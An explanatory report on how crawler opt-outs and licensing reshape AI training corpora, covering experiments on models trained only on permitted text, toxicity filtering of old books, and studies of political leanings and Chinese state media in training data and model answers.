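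In August 2026 Cloudflare introduced Bot Preference Sync, which rewrites a site's robots.txt to match the choices in its Cloudflare account. Domains that carry advertising now refuse training by default, according to *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026). The older managed robots.txt file is still off until the owner switches it on, according to Cloudflare's documentation.

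Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the new controls as a way for websites to stay in search results while refusing training, under an approach Cloudflare shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Manic's *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* (2026) observes that the three settings don't let a website set a different policy for each crawler. They would not suit a newspaper that has licensed its articles to OpenAI and wants to block other companies' crawlers.

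### How refusals change the mixture

When some sources refuse more often than others, the proportions of what remains change. If a source made up a share w of the old corpus and a fraction r of it refuses, its new share is

new share = w(1 − r) / Σ w(1 − r), with the sum taken over all sources.

Suppose a collection has 100 news pages, 90 from reputable sites and 10 from misleading ones. With refusal rates of 60 percent for reputable sites and 9.1 percent for misleading ones, the collection keeps 90 × 0.4 = 36 reputable pages and 10 × 0.909 = 9.09 misleading ones. The misleading share rises from 10 percent to about 20 percent (9.09 / 45.09) because the collection loses a much larger fraction of its reputable pages.

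This calculation assumes that every refusal applies to the crawler collecting the corpus, that the crawler obeys, that all sites are the same size, and that the refused articles are not available anywhere else. The real shift is probably smaller, mainly because two of these assumptions are wrong.

The 60 percent rate counts sites that barred at least one of 63 AI crawlers. Only refusals of CCBot affect a corpus made from Common Crawl, and in May 2025, 48.3 percent of reputable sites and 3.1 percent of misinformation sites refused it. At those rates, the share from misinformation sites rises from 10 to about 17 percent. The rise is smaller still if misinformation sites' servers also block CCBot more often than their robots.txt files suggest, as they did with ClaudeBot.

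Articles on sites that refuse crawlers are also available elsewhere. Other sites republish news agency stories, some companies buy licences, and Common Crawl still distributes pages it collected before the refusals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, and found that more than 20 percent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, from those pages. A developer who trains on both old and new crawls keeps most of the older reporting and mainly loses coverage of recent events, for which no older copy exists.

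The assumption about size could be wrong in either direction. If the reputable sites that refuse crawlers publish more than those that don't, more text is lost than the count of sites implies. Crawlers that break the rules reduce the loss.

News is also only a small part of a web corpus. Longpre and colleagues estimated that it supplied 11.5 percent of C4's tokens. Suppose that a tenth of this news was misleading, that 60 percent of reputable news sites and 9.1 percent of misleading ones refuse, and that other sites refuse at 3.4 percent, the rate in the 2024 audit's random sample. Reputable news then falls by more than half, from 10.4 to 4.6 percent of the corpus, while misleading news stays at about 1.2 percent. Misleading news doubles from 10 to about 20 percent of all news in the corpus, but only because there is less reputable news.

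Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared text from 2020 and 2025 in the full FineWeb corpus and found that the share from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. This is close to the drop that the formula predicts if just under half of such outlets bar CCBot. The match may be partly luck, because Common Crawl's choice of pages also varied over those years. The researchers do not claim that refusals caused the change.

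The paper also reports more text from "hyperpartisan" websites, whose share rose from 27.7 to 31.0 percent between 2020 and 2025. This finding is harder to interpret because the paper's comparison of the periods before and after 2023 gives much larger increases, of 54.6 percent for left-wing sites and 43.5 percent for right-wing ones. The direction of the change is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

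The "hyperpartisan" label is also broad. A site counts as hyperpartisan if its links on Twitter were shared overwhelmingly by registered Democrats or overwhelmingly by registered Republicans. The word pairs most typical of the left-wing group included "grants" with "NIH" and "student" with "Yale", while those for the right-wing group included "Jesus" with "God". Some of these sites are probably universities and churches, and more text from them would not necessarily make a corpus more politically extreme.

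The educational value of the text did not fall. Using the classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 9.7 percent of FineWeb's tokens since 2022 qualified for that corpus, compared with 8.3 percent before. A filter that selects for clear explanations may therefore not detect the disappearance of reliable news.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers use the pattern of refusals to adjust how often they sample each kind of source. In the example of 100 pages, showing the model each remaining reputable page about 2.3 times as often as each misleading one would restore the original nine-to-one ratio. This corrects the proportions but cannot replace facts that only the missing pages contained. If the only newspaper covering a town's council refuses, repeating articles from another town's newspaper will not teach a model what the council decided.

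## Models trained only on permitted text, 2023 to 2026

A model can learn the facts a newspaper reports without training on the newspaper if the same facts appear on other pages. Several teams have tested how far this holds by training models only on text they had permission to use, though they define permission differently. Some remove the pages of owners who have refused AI crawlers and keep the rest. Others accept only text that is openly licensed or out of copyright, and some developers pay for access.

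### Removing refused pages

The most direct test comes from Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*. They trained models that differed only in whether the corpus included pages whose owners now refuse AI crawlers. They call the resulting difference in performance the data compliance gap:

data compliance gap = score with the refused pages − score without them

The team used FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb. Many sites had added refusals after Common Crawl fetched their pages, so the team checked each site's robots.txt as of January 2025 and deleted every document that the file disallowed for the AI crawlers on the team's list. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that refusals covered more than 20 percent of a sample of the corpus's older text, so the experiment may understate how much a corpus builder would lose.

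The sites that lost the most documents mainly covered news, science and technology, and health. The overall mix of subjects hardly changed, except that news articles and pages on science and technology decreased and personal blogs increased.

Fan and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained with the refused pages averaged 42.5 percent across ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, compared with 42.8 percent for the model trained without them.

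Removing the refused pages probably did not help the model. Its whole advantage comes from one test, WinoGrande, in which a model works out what an ambiguous word refers to and guessing scores 50 percent. The model trained without the refused pages scored 57.5 percent on that test, and the model trained with them scored 52.2. On the other nine tests, the model trained with them was ahead by about 0.3 points on average. Differences this small could easily be chance. The models may also have been too weak for some of the tests to show any harm from removing the pages. On CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers to each question, both scored about 20 percent, the same as guessing.

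On a more detailed test of factual knowledge, however, the model trained without the refused pages was noticeably worse on facts that usually appear in tables, lists and databases. It was also worse at rejecting false claims worded to fool language models. The team suggests that the refused science and medical sites had supplied many of the tables, and that newspaper articles help a model reject false claims.

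### Why copies matter

The team next removed all articles from 1,158 news publishers, including those that allowed crawlers. This took out another 4 percent of the tokens, and the average score was 42.6. The model did no worse on questions about facts that had changed over time or about the truth of political claims, where news should help most.

Fan and colleagues attribute this largely to republished copies. They searched the corpus for documents that shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* article. Such documents made up 0.354 percent of the corpus before the refused pages were removed and 0.267 percent afterwards. Many of the remaining matches that the researchers read were *Times* material on other sites. Medical Xpress, a health news site, had itself republished text from elsewhere, so removing the site left the originals in place.

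Models lose less knowledge from newspapers' refusals than would be expected from the number of refusing newspapers, because copies of their reporting are republished elsewhere. These copies also make refusing less effective for a publisher that wants to keep its reporting out of models.

Some knowledge did seem to disappear with the originals. The researchers wrote 1,000 factual questions based on *Times* articles. The model trained with the refused pages answered 28.9 percent correctly and the model trained without them 27.5 percent, a difference of only 14 questions. Given the opening of an article, the second model also reproduced word-for-word stretches that were about 8 percent shorter than the first model's.

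The clearest loss was in medicine, and it appeared only after much longer training. In a second experiment, the team trained a model on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted pages, then on another 100 billion with some refused pages put back. Restoring the refused medical sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4 to 63.0. The score on claims about public health and science rose from 44.5 to 46.9. When the researchers restored medical sites in a run of only 100 billion tokens, the PubMedQA score fell slightly and the other score rose by only 0.6. The main comparison also used these shorter runs, so it may not have shown gaps that appear once a model has learned the basics.

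### Apertus

A Swiss project applied opt-outs in the same way to a much larger model, Apertus. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text is not in English.

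The team selected the million web domains that supplied the most English text and the million that supplied the most text in other languages. It read the January 2025 robots.txt of every domain it could still reach, then deleted the pages those files disallowed from its 2013 to 2024 crawls. This removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the tokens in other languages. Sites without a robots.txt stayed in, as did sites too small for the two lists, so "permitted" here covers everything except the pages disallowed by the files the team read.

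Apertus also has a safeguard against reproducing its training text word for word. During pretraining, the team left about 2 percent of the tokens out of the loss, so the model was never trained to predict every token of a passage. In the team's tests, this largely prevented verbatim recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in training. The model can still learn the facts in those passages.

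Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared their base models with others of similar size. The table gives average scores in percent.

| Base model | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta) | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 69.8 | 72.5 |

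The small Apertus model kept up with its rivals, but the large one was 8 to 14 points behind on factual knowledge. Removing pages whose sites refused crawling is unlikely to be the main reason, because the small model had the same pages removed. It could still have contributed, since a large model can retain more of the rare facts found on only one site. The project was also handicapped by a schedule that left no time to work out the best learning rate, which sets how much each batch of text changes the parameters, and by spending much of the training on languages that these tests mostly don't cover. The 70B version scored 57.0 on INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, which was the highest score in the comparison among models with public training data.

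Different teams trained these models with different methods, so the table cannot isolate the effect of opt-outs the way the smaller Swiss experiment did. It does show that a team can remove opted-out pages from a corpus of trillions of tokens and still train a useful model.

### Corpora of openly licensed text

A stricter approach uses text only if the copyright holder has actively given permission, or if the copyright has expired or never existed. The gardener's page about apple trees would stay in Apertus's corpus if she had done nothing, but the corpora below would include it only if she had added an open licence.

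*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) presents an eight-terabyte collection of mostly English text from 30 sources. EleutherAI, which had built the Pile, helped assemble the collection. The sources include research papers, code, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, US patents back to 1782, court decisions, British parliamentary debates and American books from before 1929. The team also transcribed 1.1 million openly licensed YouTube videos.

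Much of the work went into checking licences. Kandpal and colleagues warn of "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence without the right to do so. Even an honest label can mislead, as with FineWeb, whose open licence covers the collection but not the millions of pages inside it. To find openly licensed web pages, Kandpal's team searched 52 Common Crawl releases for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to one photograph on a page, so they checked the thousand largest domains by hand and kept those where the licence covered everything.

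Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, is similar in size but multilingual. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) built a third collection, the *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, for a model that the Dutch government is funding. They gathered 36 billion tokens of Dutch and added 207 billion of English, 48 billion of German and Danish, and 232 billion of code.

The builders disagree about which permissions are good enough. The Dutch team excludes anything under a share-alike licence, because a court might treat a model as an adaptation of its training text, and the model would then have to carry the same licence. This rules out Wikipedia, which the other two corpora include. The team instead took facts from Wikidata, a free database that stores each fact in three parts, such as "Willem-Alexander – noble title – Prince of Orange". A script turned each fact into a Dutch sentence, which Microsoft's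 Phi-4 model then reworded.

Kandpal and colleagues rejected OpenAlex, a catalogue of scientific papers, because they found its licence labels unreliable. Common Corpus includes 192 billion tokens of papers sourced through OpenAlex, and the Dutch corpus reuses 48 billion of them. A corpus built with caution about share-alike licences can therefore still contain papers that their authors never openly licensed.

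### How well these models perform

Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on a filtered mixture from the Common Pile beat those trained on Common Corpus and two other openly licensed corpora on every test. It also did better than the model trained on FineWeb on MMLU and ARC, which resemble school and university exams. But it did clearly worse than the FineWeb model on three tests of everyday common sense, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and PIQA, which asks how to do practical things with ordinary objects. The team points to research showing that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, all of which are scarce in the Common Pile.

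The same pattern appeared in Comma, a larger model with seven billion parameters, trained on one trillion tokens. It beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the tests, and by a wide margin on programming. It scored lower than they did on HellaSwag and PIQA.

A version of Comma trained on two trillion tokens performed about as well as Llama 2, but the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. By 2025 this was a short training run. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, beat Comma on most tests. Common Corpus holds about two trillion tokens, less than a seventh of what Apertus was trained on, and Langlais and colleagues accept that it is large enough only for small models. For now, the amount of openly licensed text limits these models at least as much as its quality does.

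Pleias trained two small models of its own. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 79.7 percent on a multilingual grammar test, close to the 79.9 percent of Google's Gemma 3 1B. On a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, where guessing scores 50 percent, it scored 52.6 percent to Gemma's 59.4. This resembles the Common Pile's weakness, though the corpus may not be the cause, since an Ai2 model of about the same size trained on ordinary web pages scored only 51.7 percent.

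### Old, official and learned writing

Permitted text is easiest to get from governments, from researchers whose funders require them to allow reuse, and from books old enough to be out of copyright. Corpora of permitted text, such as Common Corpus, therefore differ from the web in subject, style and age.

| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Books and newspapers out of copyright | 886 billion | 44% |
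| Government, legal and financial documents | 407 billion | 20% |
| Code | 283 billion | 14% |
| Scientific papers | 281 billion | 14% |
| Wikipedia, Stack Exchange, YouTube transcripts and similar | 73 billion | 4% |
| Facts from Wikidata | 68 billion | 3% |

Documents from the US patent office supply 200 billion tokens, more than twice as many as Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and YouTube combined. Latin accounts for 36 billion tokens, 16 times as many as Chinese. Langlais and colleagues compared their sources with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb and found that fewer than 2 percent of the pages overlapped.

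Common Corpus contains old text largely because of copyright law. In most countries, copyright lasts until 70 years after the author's death, and librarians often cannot find out when a minor author died. Pleias therefore kept only works from before 1884 for several European languages. Van Oort and colleagues note that most of the Dutch text in the corpus is about 140 years old.

Their own corpus is more modern but very official. Documents from municipal councils make up 39 percent of its Dutch text. Another 17 percent is YouTube transcripts machine-translated from English and Spanish. Dutch web pages with a verified open licence supply about 40 million tokens, or 0.1 percent. A model trained on this corpus therefore learns from many planning decisions but very little informal writing between neighbours.

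Van Oort and colleagues accept this because they see a language model mainly as a tool for explaining documents that a user or a database supplies, so it needs good Dutch more than it needs recent facts. That aim is sensible for a government office but would suit a general assistant less well, because people also ask assistants about recipes, football and relationships.

### Prejudice in old texts

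Out-of-copyright text often contains outdated attitudes. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pleias proposed to deal with racism, sexism and other prejudice in the books and newspapers of Common Corpus.

Filters made for the web worked badly on this material. An existing classifier gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to harmless ones containing words such as "fear" and "army". A blocklist like C4's would have done no better, since in one collection of old newspapers "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

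Arnett and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from 0 to 3 on each of five scales: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A score of 3 meant that a passage openly promoted hatred or called for violence. Violence was the most common problem. On each of the other scales, generally fewer than 5 percent of passages scored above zero. The team used the ratings to train Celadon, a small classifier that works 40 times as fast as Llama, and proposed to treat each passage according to its total score:

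- Up to 3, with no single scale at 3: leave the passage as it is.
- From 4 to 6, or a 3 on one scale alone: keep the passage and have Llama write a content warning for it.
- 7 or more: have Llama rewrite the passage without the prejudice, staying as close as possible to the original style.

The researchers set the thresholds high on purpose, because openly licensed text is scarce and they wanted to preserve its historical character. The resulting filter is very lenient. A text that promotes racial hatred and calls for attacks on people would score 3 for race and 3 for violence, a total of 6, and would stay in the corpus with a warning attached. People also did little checking. The team chose Llama over two other models by comparing each model's ratings with human ratings of a small set of passages. Celadon's accuracy of roughly 70 to 75 percent, weighted to allow for the rarity of toxic passages,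 measures its agreement with Llama.

Adding content warnings to prejudiced passages seems better than rewriting them. Warnings might teach a model to recognise prejudice and explain what is wrong with it, which it could not learn from a corpus with every such passage removed. Rewriting falsifies the record, so a model trained on a cleaned-up newspaper from 1890 will learn that people then were more tolerant than they were. Arnett and colleagues tested the classifier but not a model trained on the treated text, so the effect of either treatment on a model's behaviour is unknown.

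The Dutch team knowingly kept archives with a lot of harmful content because the archives record Dutch history, but it generally repeats risky collections less often in training. Kandpal and colleagues filtered the Common Pile with classifiers trained on modern online comments. Similar classifiers had failed on Pleias's old books.

The Apertus team repurposed the Pleias ratings to train classifiers, treating any passage with a score above zero as harmful. It then removed the highest-scoring 5 percent of web pages in each of nine languages. Most of the scores above zero had been for violence, so this filter may have deleted some war reporting and crime news along with hateful text. Removing 5 percent from every language also assumes that each has the same share of harmful pages.

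### Buying permission

Commercial developers have signed licences with many large publishers since 2023. OpenAI has agreements with publishers including the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the *Financial Times* and News Corp. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI but licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Reddit now charges for its posts, although OpenAI used its users' votes to help choose web pages in 2019 without paying. Before going public in 2024, Reddit told investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. Google and OpenAI have both announced deals with Reddit.

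Contracts between AI companies and publishers are mostly secret. Some cover training, others cover showing extracts in a chatbot's answers, and some cover both, so a deal is weak evidence that a publisher's archive is in a pretraining corpus. Companies don't publish how many tokens they bought or how often they repeat them in training. Without those figures or a comparison model trained without the purchased text, outsiders cannot tell what the purchases changed.

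The Dutch project discloses more about quantities. Its full corpus includes about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed from the national consortium of news publishers and other partners, in addition to the 36 billion in the public corpus, so licensed text makes up about two-fifths of its Dutch text. The team publishes descriptions of the licensed material but not the text itself. Van Oort and colleagues report no test scores for models trained with or without the licensed text, though the team is well placed to compare them.

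The second experiment by Fan and colleagues is the closest public test of what a developer gains from a licence, because it put refused pages back late in training, much as a developer does after signing one. When the team restored refused news sites in the longer training run, the score on questions from Reuters articles went from 65.1 to 64.6, and the score on facts that had changed over time went from 52.8 to 54.1. The researchers saw a consistent signal only in the medical tests. This suggests that a medical publisher's text is worth more than a newspaper's, at least to a developer who cares about test scores.

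A company that licenses a news archive would probably gain more than the experiment suggests. The experiment included news only in its natural proportion, while a company can repeat a good archive several times in training. A licence can also cover articles behind paywalls and articles newer than any free crawl. The licence may be worth its price even if it doesn't improve the model, because it removes the risk of a lawsuit.

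### Values and political stance

Almost everything these teams measured was knowledge or skill. Fan and colleagues came closest to politics with a set of claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which tests whether a model can tell true claims from false ones, not which party it favours. The tests for Comma and the Pleias models covered facts, common sense, grammar and code. None of these experiments compared the political opinions or conduct of two models that differed only in whether they were trained on refused pages.

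The reassuring results on knowledge do not extend to opinions. A model can still learn a fact as long as some of the remaining pages state it, which is why republished copies were so useful. The opinions a model treats as normal depend on how often each one appears in its training text, and removing a group of sources changes those frequencies. The change is probably modest for the Swiss corpora, since their mix of subjects stayed nearly the same. But a model trained on a corpus that is nearly half old books and newspapers might well express unusual views about empire or the role of women, even after filtering.

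The Apertus team set its model's values in post-training. It wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 principles, including preventing harm and keeping humans in control, and surveyed 163 Swiss residents about them. On average, 97 percent of those with an opinion agreed with each principle, which is unsurprising because the principles are so general. The team then collected possible answers to controversial questions, had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B score each one from 1 to 9 for how well it followed the charter, and used the scores to guide Apertus's training. Apertus's developers documented their own corpus with great care, but this method let a model trained on a secret corpus have some influence on Apertus.

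Hernández-Cano and colleagues also ran safety tests on the finished Apertus. These tests cannot separate the effect of the corpus from that of the charter, because there is no second version trained with the refused pages included. The small models from the first Swiss experiment come in suitable pairs, but they can only guess at common-sense questions, so they are unlikely to give consistent answers about taxation or immigration. A proper test would need a pair of larger models, each tested before and after post-training.

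## What corpora teach models about politics and governments, 2023 to 2026

The experiments with permitted text did not examine political opinions, but other researchers have studied them directly. Some train an existing model further on political text and measure how its answers change. This can prove that text alters a model's stances, but ordinary pretraining is never so one-sided. Others compare the politics of a real corpus with the answers of the model trained on it, which is more realistic but shows only a correlation.

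### Further training on partisan text

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on partisan news and Reddit posts. They measured the effect with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements such as "Mothers may have careers, but their first duty is to be homemakers." The answers produce two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic views, from left to right, and one for social views, from liberal to conservative.

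Neither model could reliably fill in a questionnaire. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so the team gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "endorse" with those of "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote several replies to each statement, and a separate program classified whether each reply agreed with the statement.

Researchers built six corpora of similar size, three from news and three from Reddit forums, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning versions of each. They removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful. After further pretraining, the models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the largest shift, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit moved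 RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news moved it by 0.64, but news had the larger effect on its economic score. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

The shifts also affected hate speech detection when Feng and colleagues trained the partisan versions of RoBERTa for that task. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 on hate speech against Black people and 85.1 on hate speech against white people, while the version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed these differences.

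This is causal evidence, because the versions of each model differed only in the added text. But the models were small and had no post-training, and the questionnaire is a crude measure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it centres on Western debates and that critics find its scoring unclear. RoBERTa's score also depends on which verb it predicts after "I", so training on a forum where people often write "I disagree" might change the score for reasons that have little to do with politics.

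### The tilt of open corpora

Ordinary corpora contain all kinds of political text, along with a great deal of text that isn't political. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured this mixture for three families of open models with different corpora. They drew random samples of roughly 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two mid-sized language models then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral (which included everything non-political).

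| Dataset | Model trained on it | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, main pretraining | Olmo 3 7B | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3, final part of pretraining | Olmo 3 7B | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining | Falcon2 11B | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile, pretraining | Pythia 12B | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instructions with answers, post-training | Olmo 3 7B | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
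| Pairs of better and worse answers, post-training | Olmo 3 7B | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The margin is widest in the post-training data, although that data contains less political content overall. Left-leaning documents more often discuss minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discuss taxation, Christianity and gun laws.

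The accuracy of the ratios depends on the labels, which Ceron and colleagues checked against news articles that people had rated. The labelling models found 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On a small set of web documents with a clear leaning, they found 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Because the models miss more left-leaning text, the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text may be higher than those in the table.

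False alarms are harder to assess. The labelling models gave a political leaning to 14 percent of the neutral news articles. They must make this mistake less often on ordinary web pages, most of which are not about politics. But neutral documents make up 94 percent of the Dolma 3 sample, so if the models mislabelled 2 percent of them, those errors would be almost a third of all the documents counted as political. The models' instructions also define left and right by American parties and list social programmes and regulation as progressive causes, so they could easily label a European conservative's defence of public health care as left-leaning.

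The team also looked for this tilt by counting documents from well-known American news outlets. Left-leaning outlets supplied 1.09 percent of Dolma 3 and right-leaning ones 0.20 percent. This imbalance looks much larger partly because the list has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. Per outlet, the left-leaning ones supplied about one and a half times as much. The count supports the direction of the tilt, but it is not a fully independent check because it includes only documents that the labelling models had already marked as political.

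These corpora contain mostly older web pages. Left-leaning outlets have since refused AI crawlers more often than right-leaning ones, though less often than neutral ones, so newer crawls may lean less left.

### Comparing a corpus with its model

Ceron and colleagues then asked whether models take the positions that are common in their training data. They chose eight policies, including a larger welfare state, stricter limits on migration and more environmental protection. For each policy, another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which documents supported it and which opposed it. The corpus's stance is

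stance = (S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. If 80 documents favour a larger welfare state and 20 oppose it, the stance is 0.6.

To find the models' stances, the team used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. For example, agreeing with free childcare for at least three days a week counts as support for a larger welfare state. Models often change their answer when the wording changes, so the team used six versions of each statement, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and combined them with 12 instructions. Each model answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The average for a policy runs from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support).

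Each combination of model and dataset has eight pairs of numbers. The correlation between the paired numbers averaged 0.88 across seven combinations. It was between 0.91 and 0.96 for the versions of Olmo 3, 0.88 for Falcon2, and 0.66 for Pythia. Pythia's correlation was not statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable.

The average correlation of 0.88 is based on only eight policies, too few to prove a relationship. For Falcon2, the data are compatible with any correlation from 0.46 to 0.98. Five of the seven combinations involve stages of a single model, Olmo 3, so their results are not independent.

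A more serious difficulty is that the pretraining corpora take very similar stances on the eight policies, with an average correlation of 0.96. Olmo 3 would therefore probably match the Pile almost as well as it matches its own corpus. The result can't show whether a model learned its opinions from a particular corpus or just supports widely popular policies, such as protecting the environment. Ceron and colleagues call their correlations "associative rather than causal" and leave it to future work to test whether changing the data changes the model's stances.

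Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished model on the eight policies, though more weakly, so post-training can't have created the whole pattern. The instruction examples used in post-training express a stronger stance than the pretraining corpora on five of the eight policies and probably reinforced that pattern. But base models answer questionnaires erratically, so the base model's weaker stances may partly reflect a failure to follow the instructions.

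### Chinese state media in a web corpus

Waight, Yang and colleagues argued from six studies in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026) that governments which control their press already influence models made abroad, because they shape the text that crawlers find. Their main case was China, where the publicity department scripts some news articles that many newspapers then print, and researchers can trace the wording.

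The first study searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from the Common Crawl derivatives OSCAR and mC4. The team compared its 189.5 million Chinese documents with scripted articles and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app run by the Communist Party. A program split each text into overlapping five-word sequences and scored the similarity of the sets from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Documents that scored at least 0.2 counted as matches. Two articles of equal length would reach that score if they shared a fifth of their sequences, far more than chance would produce.

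About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, matched state wording. The rate reached 24 percent among documents that mentioned the party's plenums (meetings of its central committee). The overall rate is less informative because most web pages have nothing to do with politics. A model learns about China's government mainly from pages that discuss it, where state wording is far more common.

The study's most widely repeated figure is that state media was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the team's companion website, gives the basis for it. The state media figure, 1.64 percent, includes any page on any site that shares enough wording with state media, while the Wikipedia figure includes only pages on Wikipedia's own domain, not copies elsewhere. The comparison therefore exaggerates the imbalance, though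 hardly by enough to reverse it. Pages from Chinese government and court websites alone made up 1.65 percent of the Chinese documents whose source the team could identify.

The second study looked for traces of state media in commercial models, because CulturaX is not the corpus used to train ChatGPT or Claude, and a company could have filtered state media out of its own data. The researchers picked phrases distinctive of state media, gave the models the first half of each and compared the continuation with the original. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3 and 10 percent of the phrases, at least as many as they completed from ordinary Chinese web text.

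The scoring allowed small differences, so completed phrases did not always match word for word. *Memorization Evidence*, another page on the companion website, reports higher rates for models from 2026, but those models, unlike the older ones, were told to continue the text without comment. The results make it very likely that the companies trained on pages containing state phrases, but can't show whether those pages were official or came from ordinary sites that had repeated the wording.

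### An experiment with 6,400 documents

Only the third study shows cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model, and pretrained it further on Chinese documents. They chose it because it had been trained on little or no Chinese state media, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They asked questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared each answer with one from a version that had received instruction training but no extra pretraining. If the new text had no effect, the further-trained model would give the more favourable answer about half the time. After 6,400 scripted news articles, it did so nearly 80 percent of the time.

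Further training on 64,000 articles could sharply change a model's answers. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, with power concentrated in the central government. The further-trained model answered that it was not, and described China's socialist system as a form of democracy.

The team repeated the training with other state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, and with general Chinese web text from CulturaX. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text, including the scripted news, made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect and general web text the smallest. This comparison matters more than the figure of 80 percent because some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind. General text may have this effect because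 it includes state media too, or because censorship leaves little open criticism of the government in ordinary Chinese writing. The extra effect of the scripted articles must come from something about the articles themselves.

The change carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly those with similar scripts, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese. Languages that share characters also share tokens, so training on one adjusts some of the parts of the model used for the other.

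The experiment used a far higher concentration of state media than any ordinary corpus would contain. Every extra document was a scripted article, whereas about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matched state media. The articles were also added at the end of pretraining, and the researchers advise caution because recently added documents have more influence on a model, as they explain for general readers in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. The experiment shows that state media can change a model's answers, but not how much of any commercial model's behaviour comes from this source.

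### Commercial models in two languages

If commercial models learned about China from Chinese state media, they should describe its government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies tested this by asking the same questions in both languages. People compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which language each came from. For questions about China, they rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75.3 percent of the time. Their ratings showed no meaningful difference between the languages for other questions, so the model was not simply more favourable in Chinese on every subject.

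Language models judged a larger set of answers. Osmonbekov reports that they preferred the Chinese answer in 68.8 percent of pairs for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5, 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude 3 Opus. The GPT-3.5 figure is close to the human raters' result, which gives some reassurance that the automatic judges are reliable. The gap also appeared with questions real users had typed into chatbots.

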